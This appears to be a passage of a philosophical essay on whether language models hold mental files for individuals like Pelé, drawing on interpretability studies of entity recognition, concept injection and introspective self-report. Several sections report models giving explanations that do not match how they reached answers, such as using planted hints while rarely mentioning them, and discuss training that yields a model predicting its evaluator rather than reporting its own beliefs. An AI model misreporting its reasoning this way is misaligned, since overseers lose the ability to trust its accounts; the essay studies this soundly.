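Some features mark whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 that respond to athletes, films, cities and songs the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions about familiar entities, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent answers about unfamiliar ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) similarly got Claude 3.5 Haiku to say that Michael Batkin, a person they had made up,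 plays chess.

A feature of this kind resembles a check on whether the model has stored information about someone before it tries to retrieve it. Because the feature responds to names, it could mark "Pelé" as known and his full name as unknown. The model would then have information about him but fail to retrieve it when given his full name.

### Recall through an object the prompt doesn't name

A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this in its activations, without writing the word "Texas". When they replaced its Texas features with California features taken from a different prompt, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

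This is better evidence for a file than the bridge experiment was. A description activated the model's representation of Texas, and the model used that representation to find a specific fact. The representation still worked when the researchers moved it into another sentence. But they also found a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model didn't rely entirely on its representation of Texas.

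The order of the layers can prevent such recall. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions on which models failed to take the second step. They copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one such change produced the right answer. They tried many changes for each question, which made a success more likely, but the result still suggests that a model sometimes identifies the unnamed object only after the layers that hold the facts about it have run.

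### Individuals introduced in a prompt

A prompt can also introduce people the model has never encountered: "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand." To say where Alice lives, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that models do this by adding a kind of label to the activations, with one label shared by Alice and France and another by Bob and Thailand. When they swapped the two people's labels, the model answered as if Alice and Bob had swapped homes. When they also swapped the countries' labels, the model gave its original answers again, as expected if it only checks which person and country have matching labels.

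*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models can identify an individual by its position in a list, but that this becomes less reliable for middle positions as the prompt introduces more individuals. Models then rely more on the words attached to each individual, or on a direct pointer to the answer.

Within a conversation, these labels do much of what a file does. They keep individuals apart, and a model can attach new information to them immediately. This may be why GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt but not one from its training, and how a model can link Pelé's two names in a conversation when its weights don't link them.

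### One file, several files or none

The evidence for a single file is strongest for objects that are common in the training text, such as Texas. In that case, several routes lead to one internal state, and changing that state changes the answers in the expected way. The condition about new information is the hardest to meet. Meng and colleagues found that editing a fact in a model's weights didn't change the fact in the reverse direction. If an update affects answers in only one direction, the model doesn't have a single record that it uses for every later question.

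For most familiar objects, the best description seems to be a shared state that common names lead to, plus separate entries that the model can reach only from some names or in some directions. In terms of mental files, this is closer to several linked files than to one, though some of the links work in only one direction. The model may have no file at all for a person like Rosa Teixeira.

We shouldn't expect an exact count of a model's internal representations of an object. When Templeton and colleagues trained larger autoencoders on the same model, a single feature for San Francisco was replaced by two and then by eleven more specific ones. The number of features depended on the size of the autoencoder, so we can't count the model's representations by counting features.

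Interventions could still show boundaries between representations. Suppose researchers changed the internal state that "Pelé" produces. If this also changed the model's answers to questions that use "O Rei", but never its answers to questions that use his full name, the model would have a separate representation of him under his full name, whatever features an autoencoder found. If the boundary moved with the topic of the question or the layer the researchers changed, the model would have no determinate number of representations of Pelé, although each answer would still have a definite cause.

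## When a system's report about itself conflicts with its other outputs

Language models sometimes describe themselves in ways that don't fit the rest of what they do. People are also sometimes wrong about what they know. A man may insist he has forgotten all his French and then follow a conversation in it.

Suppose a user asks a model who Edson Arantes do Nascimento was, and it replies that it has no information about him. When the user asks it to guess where he was born, it answers "Três Corações", the Brazilian town where Pelé was born. The model would be unlikely to name that town by chance.

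Another model agrees that Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento were the same man. A few questions later, it says that Pelé was a footballer and that Nascimento was an actor.

These two examples are invented, but a real model has misdescribed how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

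### Sincere, reflective and competent assent

The disquotation principle lets us infer a belief from a speaker's assent only if the speaker is sincere, has reflected and understands the words. A model that discusses Pelé's career sensibly seems to understand "Pelé was a footballer". But self-reports often contain verbs such as "believe" and "know", which models have handled less well.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation. In one task, a user says "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. The models gave it 92.1% of the time when X was true but only 54.4% of the time when X was false. They did better with other people's false beliefs, at 80.7%. When a user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, GPT-4o denied that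 they believed it, because it had no record of the award.

Later work suggests that the models could do the task but often answered a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the same statements to ten open-weight models and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember" and 28 points higher with "I believe", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". We would expect this from a model that checks whether the claim is true, since it will tend to deny that the user doubts a true claim.

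When Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, the version of the study presented at the ICML conference, covers nine models and reports a rise from 51% to 88% with an instruction not to check facts. We can't tell from either set of results how the strongest closed models would do.

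Checking the facts may be the right way for a model to answer a question about its own beliefs, though it is the wrong way to find out what a user believes. Philosophers such as Gareth Evans and Alex Byrne have pointed out that people usually answer "Do you think it will rain?" by considering the weather, not by examining their minds. A model does the same if it answers "Do you believe that Pelé was a footballer?" by considering whether he was one. This method doesn't work for "Do you know who Edson Arantes do Nascimento was?", because no fact about Nascimento determines whether the model knows who he was. The model has to try to recall something about him or rely on some sign of whether it could.

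The disquotation principle applies only to reflective answers, which excludes slips and careless ones. We could remind the model that called Nascimento an actor that it has just identified him with Pelé, and let it reason in writing. If it then corrects itself, its earlier answer wasn't reflective, and we shouldn't use the principle to infer a belief from it.

But a model's written reasoning may look like reflection without being what produces the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option in a series of multiple-choice examples was always the first. Models followed the pattern and chose the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of cases.

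### Why training can't guarantee sincerity

Sincerity is the hardest condition to check, because we would need to compare what a model says with what it believes. Developers might hope to produce sincere models by rewarding correct answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that this can't guarantee success, even if every reward during training is correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

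1. An evaluator rewards a model for giving the answer that the evaluator considers most probable.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations.
3. A sufficiently capable model can then earn full reward by giving its own best answer, or by predicting what the evaluator would consider the best answer.
4. If the training method has no preference among models that perform perfectly during training, it may produce either kind.

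Developers might train a model to judge whether code works, using code that an engineer can check. The model might learn either to report whether the code works or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would give different answers only when the code had a fault that the engineer would miss.

The theorem shows only that training may produce a model that predicts the evaluator, not that this is likely. It also applies only to methods that judge models by their behaviour. Developers who could read a model's beliefs from its activations might be able to reward honesty directly, though they would first have to solve the problems with probes that Herrmann and Levinstein describe.

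For questions about Pelé, the theorem's assumptions about names matter most. The theorem represents the world as a set of variables, such as the temperature or whether the sun is shining. It assumes that every variable has exactly one name, that each question refers unambiguously to one variable, and that the model has the same variables as the world. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value of that variable according to the model.

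Pelé and Nascimento are the same man, so his profession would be one variable with two names. A model that represented him as two men would have two variables, say with the value "footballer" for Pelé and "actor" for Nascimento. If someone asks the model what Nascimento did, the definition of honesty doesn't specify which of these variables the question is about. The honest answer would be "actor" if the question is about the man the model associates with the full name, and "footballer" if it is about Pelé, however we name him. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that such differences in how a model divides up the world make honesty hard even to define.

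### Whether models can predict themselves

A sincere report can still be wrong if the speaker has no good way to learn about what it describes. People seem to have *privileged access* to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your behaviour or what you tell them.

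Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model, A, to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and another, B, on records of A's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, A predicted its own behaviour more accurately than B predicted it, so A seems to have used information that B couldn't get from the records. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a related result, that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training it to explain another model.

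But A could have worked out what it would do by starting to do it, without examining any of its states, as you might predict your answer to a riddle by solving it. This would be a kind of privileged access, since B can't run A's computation, but it wouldn't help A explain *how* it reached an answer.

Other experiments found no such advantage. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Song and colleagues also re-examined a finding about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that the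 model's estimates followed the style of the sentence, not the actual setting. A reader who knew that wild prose suggests a high temperature could have made the same estimates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models.

A similar problem affects a test of belief in particular. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements that conflicted with stored facts, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They calculated from the activations how strongly each answer was represented, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared the models with a simple classifier that received only the initial vectors for two words, such as "France" and "Rome". Llama 3 70B had correctly predicted the level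 for the stored answer 46% of the time, and the classifier was correct 50% of the time. The names alone were therefore enough to match the model's accuracy, perhaps because they indicate how familiar the subject is. The model might have used its activations in some more direct way, but its score isn't evidence that it did.

### Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

To avoid such clues, researchers can change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first published in 2025. To get a vector representing a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into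 its processing, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It did so before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 failed on most trials with an injection, but the concept could still affect what it wrote. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

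Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state were different.
- This dependence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
- The model represents the state *as* one of its own states, and doesn't just put the state into words.

A model that calls itself a neural network is correct, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The injection experiments are good evidence that a model's report about an internal state causally depends on that state, but Lindsey acknowledges that they don't directly show that the model represents the state as its own.

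In open models, detecting an injection seems to be a separate ability from identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". Qwen seems to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed what it was, since we would expect its mistakes to resemble the injected concept if it had partial access to the injection's content.

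Injections also made Qwen more likely to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, 29% of the time it said it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about thoughts injected into itself, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

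Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In some trials, they did not change the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers let the models answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, neither model reliably distinguished this from injection. This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't refute it, because a system might detect a change in its state without knowing the cause, just as a person can notice that they are anxious without knowing whether a phone call or too much coffee caused it.

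Training can greatly improve performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a little extra training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts they hadn't practised on. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components a model uses to detect anomalies also help it report signals from its own processing, so detecting anomalies may be part of a more general ability. But the same work leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training.

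None of these experiments tests whether a model can report an ordinary belief about a particular person. Detecting something unusual would not be enough for that, because the model would have to identify the content of its own state. Qwen kept guessing "apple" when it had to identify that content.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a model's activations that it can report. They measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

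J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the vector of activations at the chosen layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction, calculated from the matrix J, that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The *J-space* is the part of the activations that a few of these directions can reproduce.

To test the J-space's role, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the vector's variance. But when they swapped one concept's inside part for another's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

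The method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so it partly guarantees this result. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and asked it either to continue the passage or to name the next word's part of speech. The model chose an adjective when continuing the passage, but "adjective" appeared in the J-space only when it had to name the part of speech. The model used the information in both cases but made it available for report only when asked for it.

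According to Anthropic, models also recall simple facts without using the J-space. A model could therefore produce Pelé's birthplace through a process that doesn't contribute to its answer to "Do you know who he was?" This would explain how it can deny having the information and then use it. The explanation is untested for names like Nascimento's and would be hard to test with the basic method, which finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

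### First-person belief

A report such as "I don't know who that is" is about the speaker, so we also need to know how the speaker thinks of itself. The philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess, until Perry realised that he himself was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix his own sack only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess".

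Feit (2013), in *Belief Reports and the Property Theory of Content*, explains why it is hard to say what such a person comes to believe. Suppose Valerie is a spy, and Joe reads this in a newspaper. Valerie could read the same article and come to believe whatever proposition Joe did, without realising that she is the Valerie it describes. So that proposition can't be what she believes when she thinks, "I am a spy."

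David Lewis's solution was to treat belief as *self-ascribing* a property, which means taking oneself to have it, rather than as a relation to a proposition. Valerie self-ascribes the property of being a spy, and Joe can't ascribe it to her in the same way. Some followers of Frege say instead that each person has a mode of presentation of themselves that nobody else can use. Feit objects that nobody else could then grasp Valerie's belief.

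On Salmon's view, Valerie and Joe believe the same proposition but take it in different ways. An example from Kaplan makes this view harder to accept. A man sees the reflection of someone whose trousers are burning and says, "His pants are on fire," without realising that he is looking at himself. Salmon would have to say that the man already believes his own trousers are on fire, although he isn't doing anything about it.

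A language model could have a similar gap in what it knows about itself. If its training text included an accurate account of how language models add, it might explain the two paths when asked how such models work, but still reply "I carried the 1" when asked about its own sum. To test whether a system applies information to itself, we could tell it that the assistant in window 3 is misfiling Pelé's letters. It might accept this and keep misfiling them. If it stopped once it learned that it was in window 3, that information would have played the same role as Perry's discovery.

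### The network, the instance or the character

"I" ordinarily refers to the speaker. But a chatbot's "I" could refer to the network, the running instance or the character the instance is playing.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated what models treat as their own by placing identical text in a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user or the system (which gives the model its instructions). In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations clearly distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven models could also report which messages were theirs. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, attributed a message to itself with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant's position and at most 0.07 otherwise.

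When Li and colleagues gave an assistant message the internal mark of a user message, models stopped identifying it as their own. With the opposite change, they identified user messages as their own to varying degrees. The models hadn't necessarily written any of these messages. These models therefore seem to identify their own words by a role in a particular conversation, not by which network produced them.

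Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't always accept words placed in its turn as its own. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated request, the model called the reply an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model apparently checked the word against its own earlier states. The network's parameters were the same in both cases, so those states belong to the running instance.

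This evidence fits best with "I" referring to the running instance, but it isn't conclusive. Someone with a poor memory may say "I wrote that letter" because the handwriting looks familiar. The handwriting explains why they claim the letter, but "I" still refers to them, not to whoever has that handwriting. Similarly, the mark that leads a model to claim a message need not determine what the model's "I" refers to.

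What "I" refers to also depends on the rest of the sentence. "I was trained on text from many languages" is most naturally about the network, just as "I'm parked round the corner" is about the speaker's car. When an actor playing Hamlet says, "I am dead, Horatio," he isn't reporting his own death. Similarly, if a system playing a film critic who has never heard of Nascimento says "I don't know who that is," the sentence describes the critic's knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues found the word "fictional" in the J-space when Claude was playing a character other than its usual one, so the instance may keep track of the difference between the two characters.

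### Reconciling the report with the output

The simplest explanation for Claude's account of its arithmetic is that the account is false. Training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, and the model could repeat them without any information about its own processing. To test this, researchers could disable the path that determines the last digit. If the model then got the sum wrong but still described carrying the 1, its description wouldn't depend on how it had calculated. The model may instead have taken "How did you get that?" to mean "How does one get that?" Researchers could give it descriptions of carrying the 1 and of its actual method, then ask which one matches its own processing. If it chose correctly, the original reply would look more like a misunderstanding than a failure of introspection.

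A false report is also a good explanation for the model that denied having information about Nascimento. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found may have marked his full name as unknown. Researchers could test this by strengthening a "known" feature while the model reads that name. If the model stopped denying that it knew him and gave the same birthplace as before, the denial probably came from a faulty familiarity check. They would also need to try this with invented names, to rule out that strengthening the feature just makes the model make up answers.

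Sometimes the information and the denial may both reflect what a system believes. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of these inconsistent beliefs in different situations. Philosophers call such belief *fragmented*. A model's belief about Nascimento might be fragmented if it regularly used his connection with Pelé to sort letters or guess birthplaces, but regularly failed to use it when asked who he was. The pattern would have to survive changes of wording, and the information would have to guide several kinds of action, because otherwise the model's answers might just be unstable.

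Some evidence suggests that a model can have information at one stage of its processing that doesn't reach its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reflect an injection even when the model answers that there was none. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama answered no, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and then fell in the last layers. This could be a sign of fragmentation. But if the signal affects only the probability of saying yes, it does too little to count as a separate belief.

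If the report and the other output come from different believers, whether the system recognises someone should depend on which believer is answering. The model might deny knowing Nascimento only while playing the film critic, and recognise him as soon as the user ended the game. Or an instance that had read his full name earlier in the chat might identify him, while another instance of the same network could not. When the conflict occurs within a single conversation and the system keeps to one role, this explanation needs independent support, because otherwise we could explain away any contradiction by assigning its two halves to different believers.

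If the conflict comes from a difference in modes of presentation, it should vary with the name used rather than with the role or task. If the model says that it knows who Pelé was but denies knowing Nascimento, and does so in every role and kind of task, it probably has a way of thinking of the man that his full name doesn't trigger. A difference in modes of presentation can't by itself explain the answer "Três Corações", because the model gave that birthplace in response to the same name it denied knowing.

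It also doesn't fully explain the case where the model agreed the names belonged to one man and then called Nascimento an actor, which looks more like poor recall. To check, we could remind the model that the names belong to one man just before asking what Nascimento did. If it now answers "footballer", it probably failed to use the identity earlier. If it withdraws its agreement and consistently describes two men, the agreement was poor evidence of what it believed, and we have a better case for two modes of presentation. If it still agrees there is one man but calls Nascimento an actor, its "yes" may not express a belief in the identity.
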